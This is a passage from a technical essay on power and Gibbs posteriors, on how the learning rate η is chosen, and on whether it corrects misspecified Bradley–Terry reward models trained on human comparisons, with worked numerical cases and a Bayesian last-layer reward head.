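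None of this determines η. Multiplying the loss by ten doesn't change which parameter value minimises its expectation, as Wu and Martin point out, but it changes the posterior exactly as multiplying η by ten would. If the loss is an error in metres, switching to centimetres gives the data a hundred times as much weight against the prior. Log-loss under a correct model is an exception, because probabilities have no units to choose and η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes. In every other case, someone has to set the weight of the loss against the prior, a step that Jewson and colleagues (2018) stress in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*.

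*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* (2026) argues that a loss-based posterior is a belief in the strict decision-theoretic sense only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends on the data alone. Any other loss gives what the paper calls a decision posterior, an optimal way of randomising between parameter values. A cautious training method treats the width of the posterior as doubt about the reward, but if the loss and η are arbitrary, that width partly reflects the statistician's choices.

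The older justification for Gibbs posteriors doesn't need them to be beliefs. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, trace the idea back at least to work by Vovk in 1990 and say that it developed mainly in PAC-Bayes theory. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". As Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) explain in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems*, a PAC-Bayes bound limits, with high probability, the error of any learning algorithm that returns a distribution over hypotheses. For a loss between 0 and 1, n independent observations and an η fixed in advance, a standard bound is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution q satisfies

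average loss on new data ≤ average loss on observed data + η/8 + (KL(q ‖ prior) + log(1/δ)) / (ηn).

The Gibbs posterior is the q that minimises the right-hand side. With 10,000 comparisons, η = 0.1, a KL divergence of 20 and δ = 0.05, the loss on new comparisons exceeds the observed loss by at most about 0.035. The bound holds even if the model is wrong, but only for new comparisons from the same source as the old ones. So if raters habitually favour long answers, the bound applies to how well the reward model predicts that habit.

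Flynn and colleagues surveyed uses of these bounds for choosing actions from logged rewards and found some of the guarantees surprisingly tight. However, all the algorithms they surveyed put the distribution over policies, and they found none that first modelled the reward function, as RLHF does.

### Other losses for comparison data

Log-loss is unbounded, so it doesn't meet the conditions for that bound. It also gives great weight to observations that have almost no probability under the model. Jewson and colleagues make this point about the tails of a distribution. In comparison data, the equivalent is a label that contradicts a confident prediction.

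Let s be the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice, and suppose a rater clicks the wrong button on a pair where s is 0.001. The log-loss is 6.9, so at η = 1 this one label divides the odds of the model's parameters by 1,000, relative to parameters that predicted the label perfectly. A squared loss, (1 − s)², never exceeds 1, so no label can change the odds between two parameter values by a factor of more than e^η, or 2.7 at η = 1. The gradients with respect to the reward gap differ even more, with a magnitude of 1 − s (here 0.999) for log-loss and 2s(1 − s)² (here 0.002) for squared loss.

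Some bounded losses discard information that RLHF needs. The simplest, 1 − s, also limits the effect of a stray label, but if 70% of people prefer A, its expected value is lowest when the model predicts A with certainty, so the fitted reward gap grows without limit. The fitted model then shows which response the majority prefers but not the size of the gap, which training with a KL penalty depends on. The squared loss avoids this problem because its expected value is lowest when the model gives A a 70% probability.

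Changing the loss, unlike changing η, can move the centre of the posterior no matter how much data there is. In an earlier example, where half of the raters were careful and half clicked at random, the best single rationality coefficient was about 0.65 under log-loss. Under squared loss it is about 0.67, because the two losses trade off errors differently across pairs that the model cannot fit at once.

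A robust loss does very little against a bias that most raters share. In Case 2, the votes for long answers make up 70% of the data, so they are not a few stray labels. Log-loss and squared loss both give an estimated gap of 0.85 between A and B, and the loss 1 − s makes it grow without bound.

### A regression that a lower learning rate repairs

The two-coin example in Grünwald and van Ommen's longer 2014 version of their paper shows how a wrong model can make a posterior overconfident. A statistician assumes that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, but the coin is fair. Each extra head multiplies the odds for 80% by four, and each extra tail divides them by four. After 100 flips, the counts of heads and tails differ by ten or more in over a third of cases, and the posterior then favours one of two equally wrong answers by at least a million to one. With η = 0.1, a difference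 of ten gives odds of only four to one.

Their main experiment is a linear regression with up to 50 input variables, of which only the first four affect the outcome Y, each with a coefficient of 0.1. The posterior covers 51 nested models, from one that uses no inputs to one that uses all 50. Every model assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

In one set of runs this is true, and the variance is 1/40. In the other set, a fair coin decides whether each data point is ordinary, with a noise variance of 1/20, or has inputs and Y all exactly zero. The average variance is therefore still 1/40. Grünwald and van Ommen call the noiseless points in-liers, since they lie exactly on the regression line the statistician hopes to find. Only the assumption about noise is wrong, because the correct coefficients are among the candidates and the prior gives the four-variable model a reasonable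 chance.

Over 30 runs, ordinary Bayes did very well with the correct model and very badly with the wrong one. In the runs with the wrong model, the posterior moved to more and more complex models as data came in. Its average squared error was about three times the best achievable until about 100 data points, and it also understated that error. It eventually recovered, but recovery took much longer with 100 input variables than with 50. When the model was correct, the additional variables made almost no difference.

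Power posteriors, with η chosen from the data by the SafeBayes method, avoided nearly all of this. They needed about twice as many points as in the correct-model runs to reach the same accuracy, as one would expect when half the points carry almost no information.

The repair is clearest in a version with polynomials, where the true curve was flat at zero, the candidates went up to degree 50, and about half of the 100 data points were in-liers. The average curve under ordinary Bayes swung far from zero. SafeBayes set η to about 0.4, and its curve was about as good as the one ordinary Bayes produced from the noisy points alone.

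The failure occurred with more than one prior and more than one method. It was smaller but still present when the in-liers had a little noise. Standard model-selection methods, including several forms of cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data. One alternative prior made ordinary Bayes work, but it failed again when Grünwald and van Ommen raised the share of in-liers. They admit that they deliberately chose a difficult example, and they don't prove that the failure would continue indefinitely with infinitely many variables.

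Here the learning rate clearly moved the centre of the posterior as well as its width. The centre moved because there were nearly as many coefficients as informative data points, which gave the prior a strong influence. For a linear model with this prior, the mean of the power posterior equals the ridge regression estimate with a penalty of 1/η. Ridge regression shrinks coefficients towards zero, and lowering η from 1 to 0.4 multiplies its penalty by 2.5.

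### Hypercompression

It seems odd that Bayesian inference should give more weight to bad models when a good one is available. A theorem by Barron makes this odder, because it shows that even under a wrong model, the total log-loss of Bayesian predictions cannot be much worse than that of the best single candidate. In the experiment, the Bayesian predictions did better than that candidate, and on one run they were ahead by more than 30 nats after about 90 points. If the model and the prior were right, a lead that large would have a probability below e^(−30), or about one in ten trillion.

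Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log-loss corresponds to a shorter encoding of the data. It can happen because a Bayesian prediction averages over many candidates, and the average need not resemble any of them. In this experiment, the extra coefficients in complex models absorb noise, so the inferred noise variance is small. At the in-liers all the inputs are zero and the coefficients have no effect, so the average prediction is very sharp and correct. Elsewhere the candidates' predictions differ, which makes the average more spread out. The average therefore imitates noise that varies with the input, which no single candidate can do. Cutting the variance at the in-liers to a quarter lowers the log-loss by 0.69 nats at each of them, and these reductions outweigh the extra loss from a wrong curve elsewhere.

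The posterior thus achieves a low log-loss by mixing candidates that are individually bad. This is a problem for anyone who wants the regression line or a reward function, rather than only forecasts with low log-loss.

A small η prevents this for a reason that Grünwald and van Ommen spell out. Let f* be the true density of the data, f(θ) the density under parameter θ, and f(θ†) the density under the pseudo-true parameter. Define new densities

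f* × (f(θ) / f(θ†))^η.

If η is small enough, each of these sums to at most one, so together they form a valid probability model. At θ = θ† the ratio is one and the density is f*, so the new model contains the truth. The factors that don't involve θ cancel in Bayes' theorem, so the ordinary posterior under the new model equals the power posterior under the old one. The usual guarantees for correct models then apply, and the posterior concentrates around θ†, but more slowly by a factor of about 1/η. How small η must be depends on the true process, which the statistician doesn't know.

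Hypercompression requires a model that is not convex, meaning that an average of its predictions can fall outside the model. Bradley–Terry isn't convex when there are three or more responses. Suppose one reward function scores A two points above B and B two points above C, while another scores all three equally. Averaging their predictions gives A a 69% chance of beating B, B a 69% chance of beating C and A a 74% chance of beating C. But any Bradley–Terry model that matches the first two figures must put the third at 83%. A posterior over reward functions could therefore, in principle, fail in the same way, although an experiment on linear regression can't establish how often this happens with human preferences.

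### What remains with more data

In regular models, meaning those with a fixed number of parameters and a single smooth optimum, η mainly changes the posterior's spread when the data set is large. Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies its logarithm by η at every θ, which leaves the peak in the same place and multiplies the curvature around it by η. The posterior's large-sample covariance, V⁻¹/n in the previous section, therefore becomes V⁻¹/(ηn). With η = 0.25, every standard deviation doubles. The prior can still pull the posterior's centre towards its own, but for a fixed η this effect fades as n grows.

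McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) compared the forecast from a power posterior, averaged over all its parameter values, with the forecast from the single best-fitting value. They proved that if the posterior concentrates and forecasts vary smoothly with the parameter, the difference shrinks to zero as data accumulate. This convergence is uniform over any range of η with a positive lower limit, and it holds even if η falls towards zero, as long as ηn keeps growing. The theorem doesn't require the model to be correct, and it extends to Gibbs posteriors with other losses. In simulations with normally distributed data, they varied η between 0.01 and 100 on 1,000 datasets and found that forecast accuracy was essentially the same for every η above a threshold, which fell as n grew.

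In small samples, the choice of η can affect predictions. Suppose an event is more likely than not but fails to occur in the first few trials. The best-fitting probability is then zero, and a forecaster who uses it will rule the event out. Any finite η does better, because the posterior keeps some weight on other values. In an experiment of this kind, the choice of η still made a difference on some of the simulated datasets at n = 100. Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, with 50 coefficients and about 100 points, is also a small-sample case. The theorem's assumptions never hold for Bayesian neural networks, where many different settings of the weights produce the same function. Researchers have seen tempering affect predictions there too.

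Changing the learning rate η can greatly change the uncertainty about the reward without changing the forecasts. In Case 1, where the dataset has ten copies of each of ten opinions, both η = 1 and η = 0.1 give a 70% probability that the next rater will choose A, but the interval for the reward gap is three times as wide at η = 0.1. This difference will affect a training method that lowers the reward where the posterior is wide, but a test of forecasting accuracy would not detect it.

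With any fixed η, the posterior still shrinks to a point eventually. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose a posterior that does not. As *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) describes it, the statistician imagines that the model generated an ideal dataset and that something then corrupted it slightly. Instead of conditioning on the exact observations, the statistician conditions on the ideal dataset lying within some distance ε of them. If the distance is a KL divergence and ε has an exponential prior with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a power posterior with

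η = α / (α + n).

The data then have the weight of αn/(α + n) observations, which is always less than α. With α = 100, a hundred comparisons count as 50 and ten thousand count as about 99. McLatchie and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't cover this posterior because it never concentrates. The drawback is that the posterior stays just as wide if the model is correct.

### The two worked cases again

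In Case 1, setting η = 0.1 gives the 100 recorded comparisons the weight of the ten opinions they record. The posterior's centre stays the same, and its standard deviation rises from 0.22 to the correct 0.69. If 70% of all potential raters favour A, the 95% interval contains the true gap whenever between four and nine of the ten raters choose A, which happens 96% of the time. With η = 1, the interval contains the true gap 27% of the time.

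The correction works this well because the dataset repeats every opinion equally often. If the dataset also included a second pair of responses with 100 independent opinions, η = 0.1 would make the standard deviation for that pair about three times too large, so no single η would be right for both pairs.

In Case 2 the 10,000 comparisons really are independent, but a liking for length has moved the estimated gap from −0.3 to 0.85. Lowering η has the following effect:

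| η | Weight of the data, in comparisons | Posterior standard deviation | Distance from centre to true gap, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.022 | 53 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.069 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.22 | 5.3 |
| 0.0014 | 14 | 0.58 | 2.0 |

The learning rate that repaired Case 1 leaves the truth 17 standard deviations away. To bring it within two, the statistician has to reduce η to about 0.0014, which treats 10,000 people's votes as if they were 14 or 15. Even then, the posterior puts more than 90% of its probability on A being the better response, which is false. With 100,000 comparisons, the same posterior width would require η = 0.00014.

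A coarsened posterior makes that last adjustment automatically, but the statistician has to know how much corruption to allow for. In Case 2 the KL divergence between the actual votes and those that quality alone would produce is about 0.15 nats per comparison. Setting the mean of ε to that value makes α about 6.5 and puts the truth 1.3 standard deviations from the posterior's centre. Someone who knew the size of the bias that exactly could do better by subtracting it. And if the same η applies to the whole dataset, thousands of sound comparisons between other responses also count for no more than a handful would at full weight.

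A stronger prior doesn't help much either. Suppose the prior for the gap is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, instead of nearly flat. The centre of the posterior is then 0.84 at η = 0.1 and 0.63 at η = 0.0014. As η approaches zero, the centre approaches the prior mean of 0. It would move past 0 towards −0.3 only if the prior already favoured B.

In the supplement to their paper, Grünwald and van Ommen explain that a learning rate can make a posterior concentrate on the pseudo-true parameter when hypercompression would otherwise prevent this, but it can't help if that parameter is the wrong target. In that case they recommend a different loss, such as absolute error for someone who wants the median instead of the mean. Changing the loss works when the data contain the desired quantity but the original loss picks out another one, which isn't the situation in Case 2.

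## Choosing the learning rate from data

In Case 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gave a correct interval, but the statistician could choose it only because they knew the dataset recorded each opinion ten times. Developers rarely know how wrong their model of human choice is, so they need a rule for setting the learning rate from the data.

Giving η a prior and inferring it along with the reward doesn't work. The probability of a set of votes is at most one, so raising it to a smaller power makes it larger, and the posterior is pulled towards a small η whatever the votes were. Rescaling the powered probabilities to sum to one doesn't help either. For a Bradley–Terry comparison, this gives sigmoid(η × (r(A) − r(B))). η then plays the same role as the rationality coefficient c, which can't be separated from the scale of the rewards using votes alone.

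Wu and Martin (2021), in *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions*, explain that the learning rate η is a tuning parameter with no true value to learn. Someone therefore has to decide what property it should give the posterior. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian* lists coverage, robustness and safe prediction as possible aims, and the existing rules for choosing η differ mainly in which of these they are designed to achieve.

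### Four rules and their aims

Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes, the method that repaired their regression, goes through the data in order. For each candidate η between 0 and 1, it fits the power posterior to the observations so far, computes each parameter value's log-loss on the next observation, and averages those losses over the posterior. It then selects the η with the lowest total of these averages across the data.

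SafeBayes averages losses rather than predictions, so mixing bad candidates, which produced hypercompression in the regression, doesn't improve a posterior's score. Suppose a posterior is split equally between two reward functions, one giving A a 90% chance of winning and the other 10%, while real votes divide evenly. The average prediction is 50%, which has a log-loss of 0.69, the lowest possible. The average of the two losses is 1.20. SafeBayes is meant to produce a posterior that concentrates near the pseudo-true parameter, and it doesn't directly check whether the posterior's width is right.

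Holmes and Walker's rule, from *Assigning a value to a power likelihood in a general Bayesian model* (2017), concerns how much a single observation changes the prior. They measure the change by the squared difference between the gradients of the log-posterior and the log-prior, averaged over the prior. With a learning rate of η, this information gain is η² times the gain under ordinary Bayes. They choose η so that the expected gain from real data equals the gain that ordinary Bayes would expect if the fitted model were true:

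η = √(expected gain under the fitted model / expected gain under the real process).

If the data vary more than the model predicts, the denominator is larger and η falls below one. When all the votes are on a single pair of responses, though, the fitted model reproduces the share of votes for A exactly. The two expectations are then equal and η is 1, even if every vote is a copy of another.

Lyddon, Holmes and Walker (2017), in *General Bayesian Updating and the Loss-Likelihood Bootstrap*, match the posterior to a bootstrap, a method that estimates how much a result would vary between datasets by repeatedly perturbing the one dataset available. Their version gives each observation a random weight, finds the parameter value with the lowest weighted loss, and repeats this many times. In large samples the results have the sandwich covariance, V⁻¹ΛV⁻¹/n, whereas the Gibbs posterior has covariance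 V⁻¹/(ηn). A single number can't make two matrices equal, so they equate the traces (the sums of the diagonal entries) of the inverse matrices, which gives

η = tr(VΛ⁻¹V) / tr(V).

If the model is correct, Λ equals V and η is 1.

Syring and Martin's algorithm, from *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015), tunes η by trial and error until credible regions have their stated coverage. It draws new datasets from the original one with replacement, computes a 95% credible region from each, and counts how many regions contain the estimate from the original data. If only 80% do, η is too high and the algorithm lowers it, taking smaller steps as the search goes on. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) gives 200 as the recommended number of resampled datasets. A search of 50 rounds would then require 10,000 posteriors, which is impractical if each one takes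 hours. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) speeds this up by replacing the resampled datasets with continuous random weights, but still targets coverage of the pseudo-true parameter.

### Case 1 with and without the raters' identities

With one parameter, the formula of Lyddon and colleagues simplifies to η = V/Λ. Both quantities come from the earlier sandwich calculation for Case 1. If the statistician treats the 100 comparisons as independent, V and Λ are both 0.21, so η = 1 and the posterior stays as narrow as before.

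If the statistician knows which rater gave each vote and treats each rater as one observation, V is 2.1 and Λ is 21, so

η = 2.1/21 = 0.1.

This is the correct value. Lyddon and colleagues assume independent observations, so grouping the votes adapts their method and requires information that the votes don't contain. Syring and Martin's algorithm has the same limitation. It returns about 1 if it resamples single votes and about 0.1 if it resamples whole raters. If a developer deletes rater identities from a dataset, neither method can detect this kind of error.

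The formula also shows that using one η for the whole dataset can give intervals of the wrong width. Suppose the dataset also contains a second pair of responses with 100 independent votes, again 70% for one side. The correct rate is 0.1 for the copied pair and 1 for the independent pair, but the rule returns their average, 0.55. This makes the interval for the copied pair less than half as wide as it should be and the interval for the independent pair about a third too wide.

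In Case 2 the votes are independent and Λ equals V, so the formula gives η = 1. The rule cannot detect that the raters favour long answers.

### Held-out data and simulated data

Cross-validation chooses the η that performs best on data held out from fitting the posterior. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference*, distinguish two ways to score that performance. One, for a developer interested in prediction, is to average the forecast over the posterior, compute its log-loss on each held-out observation separately, and add up the losses. With a lot of training data this score hardly depends on η, as the theorem by McLatchie and colleagues implies.

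For estimation, Lee and colleagues instead calculate how probable each parameter value makes the entire held-out set, and average that probability over the posterior. When the held-out set is large, only values very close to the pseudo-true parameter contribute much to the average, so it depends on the posterior density there. If the posterior is normal and its centre is a distance d from the pseudo-true value, that density is highest when the standard deviation equals d. Suppose that in Case 1, 62% of a large new sample of raters prefer A, which gives a gap of 0.49 instead of the estimated 0.85. The best standard deviation is then 0.36, which requires η of about 0.37. This differs from 0.1 because Lee and colleagues' method depends on the error in this dataset, whereas the bootstrap rules estimate the typical error across datasets.

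In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) needed a method that took less computation. Their model infers which sense of a word a writer intended, and it assumes that the surrounding words are independent when they are correlated. For each candidate η, they fit one posterior, simulate datasets from it and compare the log-likelihoods of the simulated and real data. An overfitted model makes the real data look too probable, and lowering η reduces this. They choose the lowest η at which a test doesn't reject the model at the 10% level.

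Zafar and Nicholls developed the rule on three sets of Ancient Greek texts and then tried it on ten English ones. The selected η improved the accuracy of the predicted senses on all ten, usually to nearly the best that any candidate achieved. The rule selected η = 0.4 on each of five random subsets of the data for the word "bank". But it was no use for simple linear models on small simulated datasets, and they offer no theoretical guarantee. The rule also can't detect a bias that the fitted reward has learned. In Case 2, votes simulated from the posterior would favour the longer answer just as the real ones do.

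### Coverage in simulations

Wu and Martin compared the four rules on simulated data, where they could check how often a 95% credible region contained the target. In one experiment, a linear regression assumed constant noise, but the noise was up to 100 times larger for some inputs than for others. In another, they fitted a logistic regression to yes-or-no outcomes and estimated the input value at which "yes" becomes as likely as "no". The real probability rose in two steps, which a logistic curve can't reproduce. The table gives results for the most severe version of each error.

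| Rule | Linear regression, n = 400: average η | Linear regression, n = 400: coverage | Logistic regression, n = 100: coverage | Logistic regression, n = 400: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 0.53 | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 0.78 | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89 | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25 | 69% | 73% | 24% |

In the linear regression, the estimates were equally accurate under all four rules, so the differences in coverage came from the posterior's width. Syring and Martin's algorithm had the best coverage, which is unsurprising because it tunes η for coverage. Lyddon and colleagues' formula had poor coverage in small samples. With 100 observations, its average η was 2.45, which made the posterior narrower than the ordinary Bayesian one and reduced coverage to 38%. When the errors were milder, all the rules did reasonably well.

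The logistic results matter more for reward models because, if the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, Bradley–Terry is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Every rule failed in the logistic case, and more data made the failure worse. At n = 400, the typical error in the estimated crossing point was about 0.5, but the intervals extended only about 0.35 on either side. The error barely shrank between 200 and 400 observations because the fitted curve crosses the halfway mark in the wrong place. The rules chose average learning rates between 0.82 and 1.00, much too high to compensate for this error.

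Wu and Martin then replaced the logistic model with a loss that counts the outcomes on the wrong side of a proposed crossing point. The correct point minimises this loss on average, whatever the shape of the curve. With this loss, Syring and Martin's algorithm achieved 96% coverage at n = 400 with an average η of 0.23, while SafeBayes achieved 62% with an η of 0.97. Changing the loss worked because the outcomes, unlike the votes in Case 2, contained the desired quantity.

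With enough data, every fixed η in the posterior leads to the same forecast from the wrong model, so predictions need a separate remedy. Wu and Martin (2021) instead raise each parameter value's predicted density to the power η, average over the ordinary posterior and rescale. They then use a bootstrap to tune η until the predicted upper limits have the right coverage.

In one test, Wu and Martin fitted a gamma distribution to data from a log-normal distribution, which has a heavier tail. Before tuning, the 95% upper limits held 87.6% of the time, and tuning η raised this to 94.3%. But the ideal η was about 0.67 for a 90% limit, 0.51 for a 95% limit and 0.32 for a 99% limit, so no single value corrected the whole distribution. They say that tuning can't, in general, remove the bias from a wrong model. For comparisons, raising a forecast to the power η multiplies every reward gap by η, as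 the algebra at the start of this section shows. This can correct overconfident probabilities, but any single reward function still ranks the responses in the same order.

### How selected values behave as data accumulate

Most theory about power posteriors treats η as a constant. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, examined what happens when η is instead set by a rule from the data. They simulated a linear regression 1,000 times at sample sizes up to 5,000. In half of the experiments the analyst's model was correct, and in the other half it left out an input that affected the outcome.

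SafeBayes and cross-validation of the squared error both selected an η that settled near a constant. When the model omitted an input, cross-validation of the Bayesian forecast instead selected an η that fell roughly in proportion to 1/n.

The omitted input adds noise, so the real variance around the model's predictions is 2, while the model assumes 1. A wide posterior over the coefficients compensates by spreading out the forecasts, but only if it stays wide however much data there is. The best η for prediction therefore tends to zero as the sample grows. For correct intervals around the coefficients in the same regression, η should be 1/2 at every sample size, which agrees with the formula of Lyddon and colleagues.

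When the model was correct, about half of the values selected by the same kind of cross-validation were effectively infinite, and the rest shrank roughly as n^(−0.6). Splitting the data into a training set and a test set gave the same pattern whether or not the model was correct.

A regression with one coefficient and a prior centred on zero shows how a train/test split can lead to an infinite η. Lowering η pulls the estimate towards zero. If the coefficient that best fits the test data is further from zero than the training estimate, any pull increases the test error, and this happens in about half of all splits. An infinite η puts all the probability on the best-fitting parameter, so a training method that penalises uncertainty would have no uncertainty to penalise.

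Ray and colleagues also proved that the posterior's behaviour changes at two thresholds:

- **1/n.** If η shrinks more slowly than this, the weight of the data, ηn, keeps growing and the posterior still narrows to a normal distribution around the best-fitting value. If η is proportional to 1/n, the data never count for more than a fixed number of observations, and the prior continues to shape the posterior. Miller and Dunson's coarsened posterior has this property by design.
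- **1/√n.** The posterior mean differs from the best-fitting value by an amount of order 1/(ηn), while the best-fitting value has a sampling error of order 1/√n. The prior's pull on the mean becomes negligible beside that error only if η shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

For 10,000 comparisons, the thresholds are on the order of 0.0001 and 0.01. In Case 2, an η of 0.0014 brought the truth within two standard deviations. This value lies between the two thresholds, which is why a standard normal prior noticeably moved the centre.

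The simulated patterns carried over only partly to real data. Using subsamples from a 1988 US survey of 28,155 men's wages, Ray and colleagues found that SafeBayes gave values of η close to 1, even when they removed important inputs from the model. Cross-validation of the Bayesian forecast always gave an effectively infinite η, and no rule gave values that fell as fast as 1/n.

### Choosing η for the responses a policy will produce

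These rules choose a learning rate based on the posterior's coverage of the pseudo-true parameter or its predictions on data like the training data. But over-optimisation concerns the true reward of the responses the policy finds by optimising, and those responses may look nothing like the training data.

Suppose every answer in a preference dataset has between 100 and 400 words. Quality rises by one point per 100 words up to 400 words, then stays flat. A reward that is linear in length fits these comparisons perfectly, so the bootstrap rules will choose η close to 1. Suppose the estimated slope is 1 point per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The table compares longer answers from a trained policy with a 100-word answer.

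| Length of the policy's answer | Predicted gain | True gain | Error, in standard deviations | η that brings the error within two standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 3 ± 0.15 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 500 words | 4 ± 0.20 | 3 | 5 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 words | 9 ± 0.45 | 3 | 13 | 0.02 |

The required η falls as the policy moves away from the training data, and nothing in the original comparisons indicates by how much.

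A developer could instead tune η on the policy's own responses, using new labels. The estimation score of Lee and colleagues suits this purpose better than their prediction score, which may barely depend on η. Their method assumes that the training, calibration and test data come from the same distribution, but here the calibration data have to come from a different distribution than the training data.

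The new labels also have to be better than the old ones. If the raters in Case 2 judge the policy's answers with the same bias towards length, their votes will confirm the mistaken reward. If a large set of careful raters instead judges quality alone and finds the true gap of −0.3, choosing by the estimation score gives a standard deviation of about 1.15. This corresponds to an η of about 0.0004, which gives the 10,000 biased votes a total weight of roughly four votes. With 100,000 biased votes, the total weight would still be about four. Lee and colleagues describe a related proof by a different Shen and colleagues (2023), who studied how much weight to give old data when analysing new data, such as data from a trial in adults when the new patients are children. They proved that if the true parameters of the two groups differ, the selected η tends to zero as both datasets grow.

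Checking coverage directly would require many labels. Estimating one reward gap with a standard error of 0.2 takes about 100 votes when the responses are nearly tied, so checking intervals on 200 pairs would take 20,000 votes. The tuning is also circular, because changing η changes the pessimistic reward, which changes the policy and therefore the responses that need labels. The developer would have to repeat the process until η and the policy stopped changing, and then collect new labels to test the result, since the earlier ones were used to choose η.

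Anyone with such labels could also add them to the training data. *Combining experimental and observational data through a power likelihood* (2023) does something similar in another field, giving experimental data full weight and applying η only to the less reliable observational data. If 200 careful votes are added to the 10,000 biased ones in Case 2, this method puts the centre of the posterior at 0.82 when η = 1 and at −0.25 when η = 0.001. A learning rate that applies to only part of the data can therefore move the centre a long way when the two sources disagree. Here the careful votes provide the correction, and η determines how far the biased votes can override them.

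No published study appears to have chosen η from data for a reward model trained on human comparisons. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the term "Gibbs posterior", but for the distribution over responses that RLHF aims for, with the KL coefficient β as its temperature. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) tempers a likelihood over reward functions, both during a random search over candidates and in their final scoring, but it returns a single best reward function rather than a distribution. The closest match is *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022), a theoretical paper whose scope includes learning from preferences. It uses a power posterior over models of the environment, with η limited to at most 1/2 by the theory rather than by data.

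## Computing a posterior over the rewards of a language model

The posteriors in the worked cases covered a single reward gap. A reward model built from a language model has billions of weights, and nobody can compute an exact posterior over all of them. Even a normal approximation needs a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, or about 5 × 10^19 entries for 7 billion weights. Practical methods therefore treat most of the weights as known, or train several models and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree.

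### A Bayesian linear head

The method that needs the least computation treats only the last layer of the reward model as uncertain. The layers below it turn a prompt and a response into a list of numbers z, called features, and the last layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, r = w'z. If the developer freezes the lower layers, only the weights w are unknown. In a model the size of Llama-2 7B, z has 4,096 entries, so the covariance matrix of the weights has about 17 million entries and fits easily in a computer's memory.

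*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, gives the formulas. The prior for each weight is normal with mean zero and precision λ, where precision means one divided by the variance. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak, with covariance H⁻¹. The matrix H measures how sharply the log-posterior curves at the peak:

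H = sum over comparisons of p(1 − p)uu' + λI, where u = z(winner) − z(loser).

As before, p(1 − p) is the curvature of a single comparison, and I is the identity matrix. The reward of a response with features z then has

mean w'z and variance z'H⁻¹z.

Each comparison adds precision only in the direction in which its two responses differ. The variance is therefore large for a response with features that no compared pair differed in. But responses that the frozen layers map to the same features z get the same mean and variance, even if one is correct and the other is subtly wrong.

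### Where the learning rate enters

A power posterior multiplies the log-likelihood by η and leaves the prior alone, so

H = η × data curvature + prior precision.

Suppose the reward depends on two features, politeness and repetition, and λ = 1. Raters compared 400 pairs of responses that differed by one unit in politeness, and chose the politer response 55% of the time. Each comparison has a curvature of 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, so the data precision for politeness is 400 × 0.2475 = 99. No pair differed in repetition, so its data precision is 0.

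| η | Variance of the politeness weight | Variance of the repetition weight | Ratio | Mean of the politeness weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 991 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 0.199 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1 | 11 | 0.182 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 | 0.100 |

Lowering η from 1 to 0.1 makes the variance for politeness about nine times as large but doesn't affect the variance for repetition, which comes entirely from the prior. The ratio of the repetition variance to the politeness variance therefore falls from 100 to about 11. Pessimism relies on this ratio to penalise unfamiliar responses more than familiar ones.

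The smaller contrast is correct if the 400 comparisons record only 40 opinions, ten times each, as in Case 1. But if a developer lowers η as a general precaution, a pessimistic method becomes more cautious only about familiar responses. To widen the posterior to account for repetition, the developer has to lower λ.

The mean also shrinks towards the prior mean of zero. It equals 99η/(99η + 1) times the best-fitting weight of 0.20, so it shrinks by 9% at η = 0.1 and by about half at η = 0.01. The mean weight on repetition is zero at every η, so repetition does not change an answer's mean reward.

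*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) points out that researchers use two definitions of tempering. Some raise only the likelihood to the power η, as here, and others raise the prior as well. Raising both multiplies every precision by η. At η = 0.1 the variances are then 0.1 and 10, so their ratio stays at 100, and the means don't change. This only multiplies every standard deviation by about 3.2, which a developer could also do with a larger penalty coefficient.

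The open-source library laplace, which has a mode for reward models, lets users set 1/η, which its documentation calls the "temperature of the likelihood". The library fits the posterior around an already trained model, so this setting changes H but not the centre. In a true power posterior, changing η also moves the centre, as it did in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression.

η is also easy to change by accident. In *RewardUQ*'s formulas, the centre minimises the average log-loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², while H sums the curvature of all the comparisons. Averaging n losses divides the weight of the data by n, so the centre is that of a power posterior with η = 1/n, while the width is that of one with η = 1. In the example, averaging would make the politeness weight 0.04 instead of 0.199.

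The researchers also leave the factor p(1 − p) out of H. They follow earlier work on choosing which pairs to label, where recomputing the factor after every update takes too much computation. Since the factor is never above 0.25, leaving it out increases the data's part of H at least as much as setting η to 4 would. For a pair on which the model predicts 90%, the equivalent η is 11. The researchers tuned λ and the width of the intervals, which may offset some of this increase, but the posterior doesn't correspond to any single learning rate.

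### Rewards without a zero point

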